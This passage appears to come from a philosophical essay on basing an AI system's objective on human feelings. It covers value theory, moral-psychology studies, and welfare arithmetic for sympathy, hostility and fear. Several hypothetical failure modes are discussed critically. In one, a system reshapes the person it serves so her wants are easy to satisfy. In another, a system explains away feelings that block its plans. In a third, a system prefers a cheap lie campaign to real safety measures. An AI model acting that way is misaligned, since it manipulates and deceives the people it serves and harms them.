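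David Lewis gives one of the best-known versions of the formula in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999). He proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to desire it, and ideal conditions to mean imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. On this account, an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it.

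On Lewis's theory, value depends on what people want to want, not on what they feel. A resident of the valley might grieve over the graveyard and wish she could stop caring about it. An objective based on this theory would have to reflect that wish, which a measurement of her grief wouldn't show.

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, questions Lewis's definition with the case of someone who cares a great deal about having spotless surroundings but doubts that this has much value. That doubt seems to make sense, which is hard to explain on Lewis's definition. Lewis asked critics for a detailed story in which something is valuable although we aren't disposed to value it, and thought none would be convincing. Svavarsdóttir thinks religious views can supply such a story. She concludes that Lewis hasn't captured our ordinary concept of value, though his theory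 might still work as a proposal for changing it.

She also identifies a puzzle that affects any AI objective made of feelings. We find out whether something has value by getting clear about what it is like and seeing how we respond to it. But we also appeal to value when we criticise our responses, as when a man decides that his career doesn't deserve the devotion he gives it. If the objective contains only the responses, the system has no standard for criticising them.

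### Today's responses or tomorrow's

Suppose people gradually came to approve of slavery. If value depended on whatever responses people had at the time, slavery would become right. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought this description was plainly wrong, because people would instead have become worse.

A sentimentalist can avoid this result by tying value to the responses people actually have now. In "slavery is wrong if we would disapprove of it", "we" then means people as they are today, even when the sentence is about the year 2300. Philosophers call this rigidifying the definition. A future society that approved of slavery would still be wrong by the standard of our present responses.

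Yudkowsky defends something similar in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He imagines two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, one computes the sum. The other computes what it will itself output, so whatever it outputs is correct. An AI system told to do whatever its programmer wants resembles the second calculator. Like Hibbard's happiness machine, it would better meet its objective by changing the person it serves, for example by making her strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms. Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to a fixed question, like the one the first calculator answers. People can still change their minds about the answer, and even about which arguments are good, but they do so from a particular starting point.

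Peter Railton objects to fixing value in this way. Whether something tastes sweet depends on the taster, and if our tongues changed, different things would be sweet. He thinks that what is good for a person depends in the same way on how the person responds. If our great-grandchildren come to love silence and hate music, they would not benefit from an AI system that filled their homes with music because we love it. Railton doesn't have to accept that cruelty could become right, because he thinks cruelty is wrong for its effects on the victims, who would still hate the pain.

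This suggests that an AI objective could let what counts as a good life for future people depend on their responses, while keeping the rule against enslaving them fixed. But designers would have to decide which values should depend on responses and which should stay fixed, and people who disagree about music, religion or family life may disagree about that too.

Fixing value to present responses also raises Hibbard's worry about the prejudices of past centuries, since a slave-owning society that fixed value to its own responses would have counted slavery as right permanently. Lewis's ideal conditions might help, since a slave owner who vividly imagined being a slave might stop approving of slavery, but he might also imagine it and not care. Lewis admits that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

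### Caring about the world

Decision theory does not require a person to judge plans only by her own future feelings. Some people argue that everyone must be choosing between states of their own mind, because a person's decision depends only on what is in her mind. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, thinks this argument confuses a person's present mind with her future mind. When she compares two plans, she uses her present mind to picture each future, including her own future mind and everything else in it. She can score the futures by how she would feel in them, by how many people are alive, or by how many of those people have ice cream.

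A commenter on de Blanc's essay imagines that your best friend is dying and you must choose between two pills for him. If he takes pill A, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If he takes pill B, he will die, but you will believe that he is well and living far away, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Most people would presumably choose pill A, because they want their friend to live, not just to believe that he is alive.

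Yudkowsky makes the same point about his own life in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. A futurist told him that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery, and that the real thing would be less fun. Yudkowsky agreed that this might happen and said he would make sure never to take the pills. He still thinks feelings matter. A screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room has no value to him if nobody ever sees it. He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it.

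These cases count against an objective that scores only how people's future lives feel. They are less of a problem for Aliman and Kester, because someone who knows the facts and judges both pills today can reject pill B. But a simulation check that showed people each future only as they would experience it would favour pill B, and it would also allow the secret killings.

A defender of feelings can reply that they are how people register what they value. The woman's dread of pill B is about her friend's death, just as fear of a bear is about the bear. She doesn't choose pill A to get rid of the dread. Another commenter on de Blanc's essay correctly notes that any agent knows the world only through its senses and internal states, so it has to compute even a utility function about the world from those. But that function can still be about the world, just as an astronomer who knows the stars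 only through instruments is still studying the stars.

The reply answers the objection that feelings are the wrong kind of thing to consult, but it makes them evidence of what is valuable rather than the standard for it. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes theories that treat sentiments as detectors and compares sentiments to our ability to feel heat. People first identified heat by how it felt and later discovered what it was. A thermometer now measures it more accurately than a hand. We have no such instrument for moral value, so people who accept the comparison have reason to keep consulting feelings and to check how reliable they are.

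### What a feeling might detect

Aliman and Kester include the evaluator's body, surroundings and prior experience in their formula because of Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of the brain. On this theory, the brain's main task is to anticipate and prepare for the body's needs, and it constructs every mental state from those three sources. According to Aliman and Kester, even a judgement that seems cold and rational involves affect, because the brain has only put the bodily signals in the background.

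Even if Barrett is right that affect goes into every judgement, this doesn't show that affect is good evidence of what is valuable. It would go into mistaken judgements as well as correct ones, so its presence can't help anyone tell them apart. To use feelings as evidence, an AI system would need to know whether particular feelings tend to accompany particular moral facts.

The philosopher Joshua May argues that moral judgements usually come from reasoning rather than feeling. Much of this reasoning is fast and unconscious, and it concerns such things as whether someone acted intentionally or used physical force. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies on the sentimentalists' behalf that people may well reason about the facts first and then respond to them with a feeling, as Hume thought. This disagreement matters less than it seems for whether feelings are evidence, because if unconscious reasoning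 about intention and force contributes to a person's anger, the anger carries information about both.

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray have a theory about which facts these are. They call it dyadic morality because it involves a pair, an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim whom the agent harms. The more clearly people perceive such a pair, the more immoral they think the act is. Negative feelings and broken norms also contribute to this judgment. In one of their studies, how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful.

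If the theory is correct, a strong moral reaction to a plan is a sign that people see someone harming someone else. Such reactions would help a system find victims it has overlooked. But the theory also predicts weak reactions where there is no obvious culprit or victim. The electricity grid that no human engineer could run is an example, since nobody intends the loss of control and no particular person suffers from it on any particular day. Schein and Gray also describe a "dyadic loop", in which people discuss an act, come to see more harm in it, condemn it more strongly, and discuss it again. A town's anger about a dam could therefore grow for months without anyone learning anything new about it.

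In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) gives a different account of what feelings detect, based on reinforcement learning. An AI system that learned to play Space Invaders represented screens with similar expected rewards as close together, even when they looked different. Sotala suggests that human concepts work similarly. People group situations that have led to rewards in the past, and the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept encodes how much reward to expect. On this account, human values are concepts that carry such feelings.

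A feeling can apply to something new. Sadness, for example, follows from the assessment that one has lost something valued, whatever that thing is. Sotala quotes psychologists who point out that if people became able to clone themselves, a man who wanted to do so and believed he had lost the chance would feel sad.

But a learned expectation of reward can be out of date. Someone who was attacked on a street may feel afraid there for years after it has become safe. Similarly, American law once gave landowners everything above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, a farmer's feelings about trespass didn't help decide whether planes should be allowed overhead, so courts and legislators had to ask what the old rule was for. Sotala's account is also incomplete by its own standards. It doesn't yet make new, testable predictions, and it concentrates on what people like, although people can want things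 without liking them.

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has long argued that emotions reveal moral features of technological risk. A simple risk assessment multiplies the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill. Suppose two chemical plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 500 people, or 0.5 expected deaths. One is in a town that voted to host it and shares the profits. A company built the other beside a poor town without asking anyone. The calculation treats the two plants as equally bad, but most people would be angrier about the second, and their anger is a response to the lack of consent and the unfairness.

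Roeser thinks emotions can be wrong and wants people to examine them, partly with the help of other emotions. For example, sympathy for a neighbouring town can correct a selfish fear. Her argument is convincing up to a point, but once people notice that consent is missing, a designer can add consent to the objective directly.

### Large numbers and long futures

An AI system with long-term plans would often need to compare effects on very different numbers of people or animals, and feelings are a poor guide to such comparisons. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the average was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds.

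The survey also described each number as a small share of the bird population, from far below 1 percent to about 2 percent, so a person who cared more about the species than about individual birds could reasonably give similar answers. Later surveys have often found that people will pay more to save more, but the increase is usually much less than proportional.

A 2004 experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich connects the problem more directly to feelings. They asked students how much they would donate to save endangered pandas. Some students read about one panda and others about four. When the researchers represented each panda with a dot, students offered much more for four pandas than for one. When they used appealing photographs instead, the number made almost no difference. This was a single study of students. If the result holds more widely, it would be a problem for a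 method that relies on films, because making a simulation more vivid could make viewers less sensitive to how many people the simulated outcome affects.

People can also misjudge their future feelings by overestimating how long a bad event will hurt. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked junior professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing a permanent post. The professors expected a large and lasting difference, but former colleagues who had already been through the decision reported only a small one. The study compared different people, so it couldn't show that any individual had made a mistake. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that such findings arise partly from how people interpret the questions. They said that people asked to predict how they will feel in general after an event tend to predict how they will feel about the event, but later report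 their general mood. Gilbert and his co-author Timothy Wilson have defended the original effect.

Levine's objection affects how a system should interpret a present reaction. A mourner who says she will be miserable if the valley floods may be wrong about her mood in three years but right about what the graveyard there means to her. Her dread would then be poor evidence of future unhappiness but good evidence of a loss. Simulations might improve predictions of her mood, but it isn't obvious that they would help anyone understand the loss.

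### Bad smells and bitter drinks

If an unpleasant smell can make a plan look immoral, an objective based on people's reactions will be affected by irrelevant things in their surroundings. For some years, psychologists seemed to have shown that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when exposed to disgusting smells, tastes or films that have nothing to do with the moral questions they are answering. In one influential experiment, published in 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter, neutral or sweet drink and asked them to judge six short stories. Those who had the bitter drink gave the harshest judgments.

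Later work found a much smaller effect. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 estimates and found that disgust shifted judgements by an average of about a ninth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). If judgements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen control about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the estimate to −0.01.

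Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the bitter-drink experiment in several laboratories for *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*. According to *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, from FORRT, which tracks replications, the replication failed. Some effects went in the opposite direction from the original, every 95 percent confidence interval included zero, and the statistical tests favoured no effect over the original effect.

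The question isn't quite settled, because *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reports new meta-analyses that support both an effect of disgust on moral judgement and an effect of wrongdoing on disgust. Combining 78 estimates of the second effect gave g = 0.55. On the same bell-curve assumption, a random reaction to wrongdoing would be more disgusted than a random reaction to the comparison about 65 percent of the time. So disgust carries some information about whether people consider an act wrong, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence that disgust from an unrelated source changes their moral judgements.

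Any effect of unrelated feelings on moral judgment may not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water were the most severe, particularly about moderate offences. In a second study, the vomit made people harsher about purity violations than about other offences, and the ice water did the opposite. Researchers who use cold water to put viewers' feelings on a common scale should therefore do so after the film, since the cold could affect viewers' judgments.

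These results support relying on people's judgements more than on their feelings. The experiments measured how wrong people thought an act was, and a bad smell barely changed that. But the people in the smelly room still felt disgusted. A system that recorded their valence while they considered a plan would include the disgust in full, because a sensor can't detect what an unpleasant feeling is about. People seem to be fairly good at setting aside a bad smell when they make a judgement, and an objective that measured their feelings instead would lose that benefit.

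Lasting differences between people are harder to set aside than passing influences such as smells. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 correlations from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to judge moral violations more harshly (r = 0.23). This correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in judgements and doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Still, a panel that happened to attract easily disgusted people would judge every plan slightly more harshly, whereas the effects of random smells would roughly cancel out across many rooms.

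People's words are an unreliable measure of their disgust. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022) finds broad agreement that people use the language of disgust about some moral violations and sometimes feel disgust at them, but little agreement beyond that. A resident who calls the dam disgusting may feel nauseated or angry, or may only be speaking emphatically.

### Feelings that evolution produced

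A more general doubt concerns where feelings come from. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this example, adapted from Richard Joyce, to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose feelings helped them survive and reproduce. If it would have favoured those feelings whether or not they matched the moral truth, having them is no evidence of what the moral truth is.

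Sharon Street applies this argument to all our values and concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. This would keep feelings as a guide to what is valuable by making them the standard. Nobody thinks that evolution could show our table manners to be incorrect, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. But Dale and Saad point out that such theories don't completely avoid the problem. Suppose that what is wrong depends on what people would condemn after learning all the facts. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief on learning how evolution produced it. If she would, the belief is false by her own standard.

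Other arguments apply only to particular feelings, and they would affect an AI system in different ways. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that the evolutionary origins of our values cast doubt on selfish ones but not on impartial concern for everyone. If so, the system should discount the extra horror people feel when the victims of a plan resemble them. Joshua Greene has argued that gut reactions drive the judgement that it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving five, and that philosophers have tried to rationalise that judgement. If he is right, the system should discount that reaction too, which most people would find alarming. Guy Kahane replies that Greene's evidence separates intuitive from counterintuitive judgements, whichever moral theory they support.

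The global argument is too broad to be useful here. Evolution shaped both our concern for welfare and our revulsion at killing, so a designer who accepted the argument would have no more reason to trust the first than the second. The narrower arguments deserve consideration, but they are easy to abuse. If an AI system could dismiss feelings by explaining their origins, it would have a reason to look for such explanations whenever a feeling stood in the way of its plan. It could find an evolutionary explanation for the mourners' attachment to their dead, and also for the newcomers' wish for water.

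### Is a corrected reaction still a feeling?

Almost everyone who gives feelings a role in ethics wants to correct them first, and an AI system could stop correcting them at any of several stages. One example is the woman whose mother is buried in the valley.

| Reaction | How the system would obtain it | Does she ever feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Show her the plan | Yes, now |
| Informed | Tell her that the town moved the graves decades ago | Yes, once she believes it |
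| Reflective | Give her a month to visit the new cemetery and meet the people who need the water | Yes, but she may have changed in other ways too |
| Ideal | Predict how she would react if she knew everything and favoured nobody | No |

A person's informed and reflective reactions are real feelings once she has them, but they aren't the feelings she has today. Designing a system to wait for them therefore assumes that today's feelings can be wrong.

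The ideal reaction is different in kind. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an observer who knows every relevant fact, imagines everything vividly, and is impartial, consistent and free of emotions that would distort a moral judgement. No human being can be like this, so a system could only predict what such an observer would feel. A disposition to feel something isn't a feeling, so this prediction wouldn't describe anyone's present feelings, even if it described how people alive today are disposed to react, as an unbroken glass is disposed to shatter if dropped. Aliman and Kester complain that ordinary utility functions leave out people's current mental states, and a function that used only ideal reactions would leave them out too.

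It is also unclear how a designer should describe the ideal observer. If she says that the observer must be kind and just, she must already know what kindness and justice require. If she uses only neutral terms such as "informed" and "consistent", the observer might approve of something terrible, such as ethnic cleansing. Two ideal observers who started with different feelings might also never agree. David Enoch adds that idealising makes obvious sense if there are independent moral facts to detect, just as good light helps someone see a colour accurately, but is hard to justify if the responses themselves create the facts. Hume could answer that correction is useful in practice because uncorrected feelings keep people in constant disagreement. This is reasonable, but it justifies only as much correction as people need to live together.

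Correcting even a simple error in people's feelings can require a standard other than those feelings. Suppose a system is meant to correct people's insensitivity to the number of drowning birds. If every bird matters equally, the right reaction to 200,000 deaths is a hundred times as strong as the right reaction to 2,000, but nobody can feel a hundred times as sad. De Blanc suspects that brains represent pain and joy in a way that can't track very large numbers. The system could measure people's reaction to one bird's death and multiply it by the number of deaths, but the rule to multiply would come from the designer, and people's feelings about large flocks, which were supposed to be the standard, would not affect the result.

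The order in which someone weighs considerations may affect the values she settles on. Sotala notes that when one side of a dilemma starts to feel right, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken and then count for less in the next dilemma. A woman who thinks about the thirsty newcomers before the graveyard might therefore settle on a different view than if she had thought about the graveyard first. Sotala suggests that a system could use this to nudge people towards values that are easy to satisfy, as long as their existing values approve of the nudging. That condition looks rather weak, given the cases in which people approved of each small change to themselves.

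Another reason to let people reflect for themselves, where time allows, is that they may value the reflection as well as its conclusion. Svavarsdóttir compares two ways of understanding someone who asks whether her commitments are worth it. If she only wants the correct answer, an oracle could save her the trouble of working it out. But if she wants to go through the thought and feeling involved, the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when she has just started a thriller. Similarly, even if an AI system predicted the mourner's reflective reaction perfectly, she would not have had the month to reflect if it started flooding the valley that afternoon.

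## Should feelings about other people's lives count as welfare?

A feeling can hurt the person who has it even when it is a poor guide to what is valuable, so utilitarians count a mourner's grief as part of her welfare. But many feelings are about how other people's lives go, and including them in total welfare can change whose interests an AI system serves.

### Pleasure and pain from any source

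Classical utilitarians count every pleasure and pain, whatever its source. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. Smart thought sadism repels us because sadists do harm, and the victims' suffering already counts against sadism. This view has the advantage that nobody has to decide whose feelings deserve attention.

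Amartya Sen objected by comparing two cases. In one, a government takes money from a rich man and gives it to a poor man. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. Each man's utility changes by the same amount in both cases, so if only the amounts matter, the two outcomes are equally good. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority lives among them makes them unhappy. If the majority is large enough, expelling the minority increases total happiness.

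R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, since no real Nazi's desire was intense enough to outweigh what the victims suffered. But as Chang points out, the desire needn't be very intense if enough people share it. Prejudice could also decide ordinary questions, such as whether to restrict immigration, when the other harms and benefits are nearly equal.

### Dworkin's swimming pool

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin blamed the problem on counting preferences about other people's lives at all. His 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books discusses Sweatt, a Black applicant whom the University of Texas Law School turned away in 1945 because state law allowed only white students to attend. Most Texans at the time probably preferred segregation, so a sum of everyone's preferences might have justified the policy.

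Dworkin distinguishes a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, which concerns what other people get. A white applicant might support segregation from a personal preference, because it improved his own chances, or from an external one, because he despised Black people. Dworkin argues that utilitarianism appeals to us because it seems to treat everyone as an equal. But if external preferences count, a person's prospects depend on how much other people respect or like him, as well as on their competing claims.

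Friendly preferences have a similar effect. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from her own preference and from an admirer's, which Dworkin calls "a form of double counting".

### The arithmetic of sympathy

Whether sympathy changes a decision depends on how evenly people feel it. Let wᵢ be how well person i's life goes apart from her feelings about others, and let W be the total of this for all N people. Suppose each person's satisfaction is her own welfare plus a times everyone else's:

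uᵢ = wᵢ + a(W − wᵢ)

Adding this up over all N people gives

Σuᵢ = W + a(NW − W) = (1 + a(N − 1))W

With three people and a = 0.5, the multiplier is 2. A plan with a total welfare of 10 then scores 20, and a plan with 8 scores 16. Counting sympathy doubles both scores but doesn't change which plan is better.

This holds only when the number of people is fixed. At a = 0.01, 100 people with a total welfare of 700 score 1.99 × 700 = 1,393, while 200 people with a total of 600 score 2.99 × 600 = 1,794. The larger population scores higher because each person's welfare pleases more people.

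Uneven sympathy can change how options rank even when the population is fixed. Suppose A and B each sympathise with C at 0.5, and nobody has other feelings about anyone else. Option X gives C 4 units, and option Y gives A and B 3 units each.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, own welfare only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Y, own welfare only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| X, with sympathy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
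| Y, with sympathy | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Y scores higher than X on plain welfare, 6 to 4, but X scores higher when sympathy is counted, 8 to 6. Counting sympathy gives each person's welfare a weight of 1 plus all the sympathy that others feel for her, so C has a weight of 2, while A and B have a weight of 1 each. An AI system that added up these satisfactions would work harder for popular people.

### Does anyone count twice?

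The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the charge of double counting in a 1979 essay, which Nino (1992) includes in *Rights*. The swimmer and her admirer have separate preferences, and each counts once. Ignoring the admirer's would be "undercounting", which also fails to treat people as equals. Hart's own example is the 1967 reform that legalised homosexual relationships in England. The support of heterosexual liberals may well have decided the outcome, and Hart couldn't see how anyone could complain that counting their views was unfair.

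In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin answers that Hart's point works for votes but not for preferences. He imagines a community in which many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count double. Someone who votes for Sarah's interests instead of his own has used up his vote. But someone who tells a utilitarian computer that he also wants Sarah to do well does not reduce the weight of his other preferences.

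The arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose a fourth person, D, whom nobody loves, joins A, B and C in the example. If the system adds up satisfactions, the four weights are 1, 1, 2 and 1, so D's share of the total falls from a quarter to a fifth. If each person instead has one unit of influence, and A and B each give a third of theirs to C, the weights are 2/3, 2/3, 5/3 and 1. C's gain then comes entirely from A and B, and D keeps a quarter.

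Aliman and Kester's two formulas treat feelings about other people's lives differently. In their weighted sum, each person's weights add up to 1, so, as with a vote, caring about C leaves Ana with less weight for everything else. Their film check adds up everything viewers feel, so a viewer who is pleased for C adds that pleasure to any she feels on her own account. The check therefore favours people whom the audience likes.

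Dworkin also has an argument that doesn't depend on double counting. A Nazi wants Jewish people's preferences to count for less. Under utilitarianism, everyone's preferences should count equally, so Dworkin thinks a utilitarian contradicts herself if she treats the Nazi's wish as one more claim to satisfy. Chang considers this an overstatement, because someone can reject a belief and still count the disappointment of people who hold it. That seems right, but it has the odd result that the best policy would depend partly on how many people accept theories the utilitarian thinks are false.

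### When everyone prefers the generous option

Leaving out sympathy can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose A and B sympathise with C at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Including sympathy, satisfaction under option X is 3.2 for A, 3.2 for B and 4 for C. Under option Y, it is 3, 3 and 0. All three people prefer X, but a system that counted only each person's own welfare would choose Y.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell use conflicts of this kind to argue against every principle of fairness that depends on anything besides people's overall satisfaction. Chang replies that a principle of fairness can be set aside when everyone agrees, because nobody then needs its protection. A and B can therefore waive their claim to equal treatment.

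If the goods can be transferred, an AI system could therefore give A and B their 3 units each and let them decide what to pass on to C. It should ask them together, because if A alone gives up a unit, she loses 1 and gets back only 0.8 in sympathy. If both give up a unit, C gets 2 and each of them gets back 1.6, so both are better off. Sympathy then affects the outcome through what people agree to give up, and D loses nothing.

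### Hostility

Hostility can make a person's weight negative. If A and B each feel −0.5 towards C, her weight falls to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the system has no reason to help her. If they each feel −0.75, her weight is −0.5, and taking 4 units from her scores −0.5 × −4 = +2, even if nobody else gets anything from it.

A large group can produce the same result with very mild feelings. If 1,000 people each feel −0.001 towards C, her weight is again zero. If everyone in a city of about a million felt slightly worse than −0.000001 towards everyone else, the multiplier 1 + a(N − 1) would be negative. The system would then rank outcomes in reverse, placing the one where the city is most miserable first.

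Giving hostile feelings less weight only raises the number of hostile people needed to have the same effect. If the system counts these feelings at a tenth of their strength, it takes 10,000 people instead of 1,000. Chang therefore favours excluding hostile feelings entirely.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. A malicious person's other feelings, such as hunger or the pain of a toothache, still count as much as anyone's. Excluding resentment is harder to justify, because people also resent those who have wronged them. A system that ignored resentment might miss the anger of a poor town that nobody consulted about a chemical plant.

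Excluding only hostile feelings doesn't make the weights equal. A majority may have no ill will towards a minority but feel more warmly towards its own members. The majority's welfare then gets extra weight, which puts the minority in D's position. Harsanyi originally kept altruistic preferences in his sum, but later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should leave out all external preferences.

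### Paying for other people's safety

Governments face a similar question when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to reduce her own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and Finkel and Johnson (2018) report that many US agencies use roughly $9 million. But people also care whether their neighbours die, so perhaps agencies should add what people would pay for each other's safety.

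Whether feelings about other people's lives should count as welfare depends on what altruists care about, according to the economic results that Andersson and Lindberg (2009) summarise. Pure altruists care about another person's overall welfare, as that person judges it. Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1982 that pure altruists' concern for others should add nothing to the value of a life. Michael Jones-Lee later showed that concern should count if people care only about others' safety.

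For example, suppose a safety programme would cost Bea $100 in tax and the extra safety is worth $80 to her. Her neighbour Alan would pay nothing and be no safer, but he gives Bea's welfare half the weight he gives his own.

| What Alan cares about | Bea's net gain | Alan's concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$20 | $0 | −$20 |
| Bea's welfare as a whole | −$20 | 0.5 × −$20 = −$10 | −$30 |
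| Only Bea's safety | −$20 | 0.5 × $80 = +$40 | +$20 |
| Only Bea's money | −$20 | 0.5 × −$100 = −$50 | −$70 |

If Alan cares about Bea's welfare as a whole, counting his concern makes a bad programme look worse and would make a good one look better, but it never changes the sign of the total. This is for the same reason that sympathy spread evenly across people never changes a ranking. If he cares only about her safety, which economists call paternalistic altruism, the programme passes even though Bea would rather keep her money.

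*The Value of Human Life* criticises US agencies for ignoring what people would pay for others' safety, and argues that altruism focused on safety should count. Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, adds that if altruists care mainly about other people's wealth, ignoring their altruism makes agencies overvalue life. Such altruism is hard to measure. Finkel and Johnson asked people to judge large life-saving programmes, which left them free to think of others. The average answer implied a value per life between $5.5 million and $31.5 million, depending on how the researchers treated extreme answers.

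Alan might feel real relief if Bea were safer. If that relief is worth $40 to him, he could pay Bea $30 to accept the programme, and both would come out $10 ahead. Making Bea pay the whole tax for Alan's peace of mind is harder to defend. An AI system that counted people's worries about one another would often put a similar burden on the person they worry about, by restricting what she may do because her neighbours fear for her.

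### The price of a day's fear

Regulators have also had to consider whether fear itself is a cost. The legal scholar Matthew Adler thinks it is, and in *Fear Assessment* (2004) he proposes treating a day of fear as regulators already treat a day of headache or coughing. They would predict how many fear-days a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price. Researchers would set the price by interviewing people about what they would pay to avoid such a day.

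Suppose a chemical plant causes an average of 0.5 deaths a year, and a filter costing $15 million a year would prevent them. If preventing a death is valued at $9 million, the filter's benefits are worth $4.5 million a year, so it fails a cost-benefit test. But 20,000 people live nearby, and each spends 30 days a year in fear of the plant. At an invented price of $20 per day of fear, those 600,000 days cost $12 million. If the filter removed all the fear, its benefits would rise to $16.5 million a year and it would pass.

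The deaths and the fear are separate harms, so counting both isn't double counting. But it would be if people based the weight of a day of fear partly on how much they wanted to avoid dying. Giving every day of fear the same weight would also treat a day of nagging worry and a day of terror alike.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes anticipatory emotions, such as dread, which are immediate reactions to a risk, from anticipated emotions, which people expect to have later. This distinction helps to avoid another kind of double counting. A resident who dreads the plant today is already suffering. If she calmly predicts that an accident would devastate her, she isn't suffering yet. The system should count her devastation only as part of the accident, because counting the prediction as well would count the same misery twice.

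Adler argues that public fear shouldn't determine which risks governments regulate, because fear is only one of many effects on welfare. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has stronger doubts about following public fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that frightening risks can provoke overreaction, so governments sometimes need ways to dampen public demands. In one of their experiments, according to Reason's *Fear Factor*, students would pay four times as much to avoid the same one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer.

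Elsewhere, Sunstein considers new security measures for air travel. They may have saved no lives, and if they led people to drive instead of fly, they may have caused hundreds of deaths, because driving is more dangerous. But fear of flying can also lead people to drive, so a measure that calmed passengers might save lives even if it stopped no attacks. Sunstein's example therefore doesn't show that regulators should ignore fear, since they need to predict how each measure will affect it and what frightened people will do.

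### Fears that facts could remove

Suppose the plant turns out to be harmless, but 20,000 people still fear it for 30 days a year. The fear costs $12 million, as before. A cheaper filter would cost $10 million and remove the fear, although there is nothing harmful to filter. If the filter is the only option, then by this calculation it is worth buying.

The filter is rarely the only option. An honest information campaign might cost $0.5 million and remove 80 percent of the fear, for a net benefit of $9.6 million − $0.5 million = $9.1 million, compared with $2 million for the filter. The remaining fear would cost $2.4 million, too little to justify a $10 million filter. A system can therefore count an unfounded fear without having to do what frightened people ask for.

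Harsanyi's distinction between manifest and true preferences supports the same conclusion. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on mistakes or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned calmly and carefully. The residents' demand for a filter rests on a mistake, so Harsanyi would not count it. But their fear is also painful, and will be until something relieves it.

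The essay *Exposure Therapy* notes that many people stay extremely afraid even after they accept the facts, and recommends the treatment psychologists use for severe anxiety. Their fear deserves relief as much as a headache does. If they want treatment, paying for it would probably help them more than paying for a useless filter.

The same reasoning can go badly wrong when the danger is real. For the plant that causes 0.5 deaths a year, the filter costs $15 million and brings $16.5 million in benefits, a net gain of $1.5 million. A campaign of lies that convinced everyone the plant was safe might cost $0.5 million and remove $12 million worth of fear, a net gain of $11.5 million. The campaign would score higher than the filter even though the deaths would continue. An objective that prices fear therefore needs a separate rule against deception. It also needs a duty to warn people, since the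 cheapest way to prevent fear of a hazard is often not to mention it.

### Sorting the valley's reactions

A system planning the dam might find all of the following reactions among the residents.

| Reaction | What it adds to the welfare total |
|---|---|
| Sleepless nights over the graveyard | A real harm for as long as they last |
| A calm prediction of being sad in three years | Nothing yet: the sadness counts if it comes |
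| A calm wish that the newcomers get water | Nothing: the total already includes the good the water does them |
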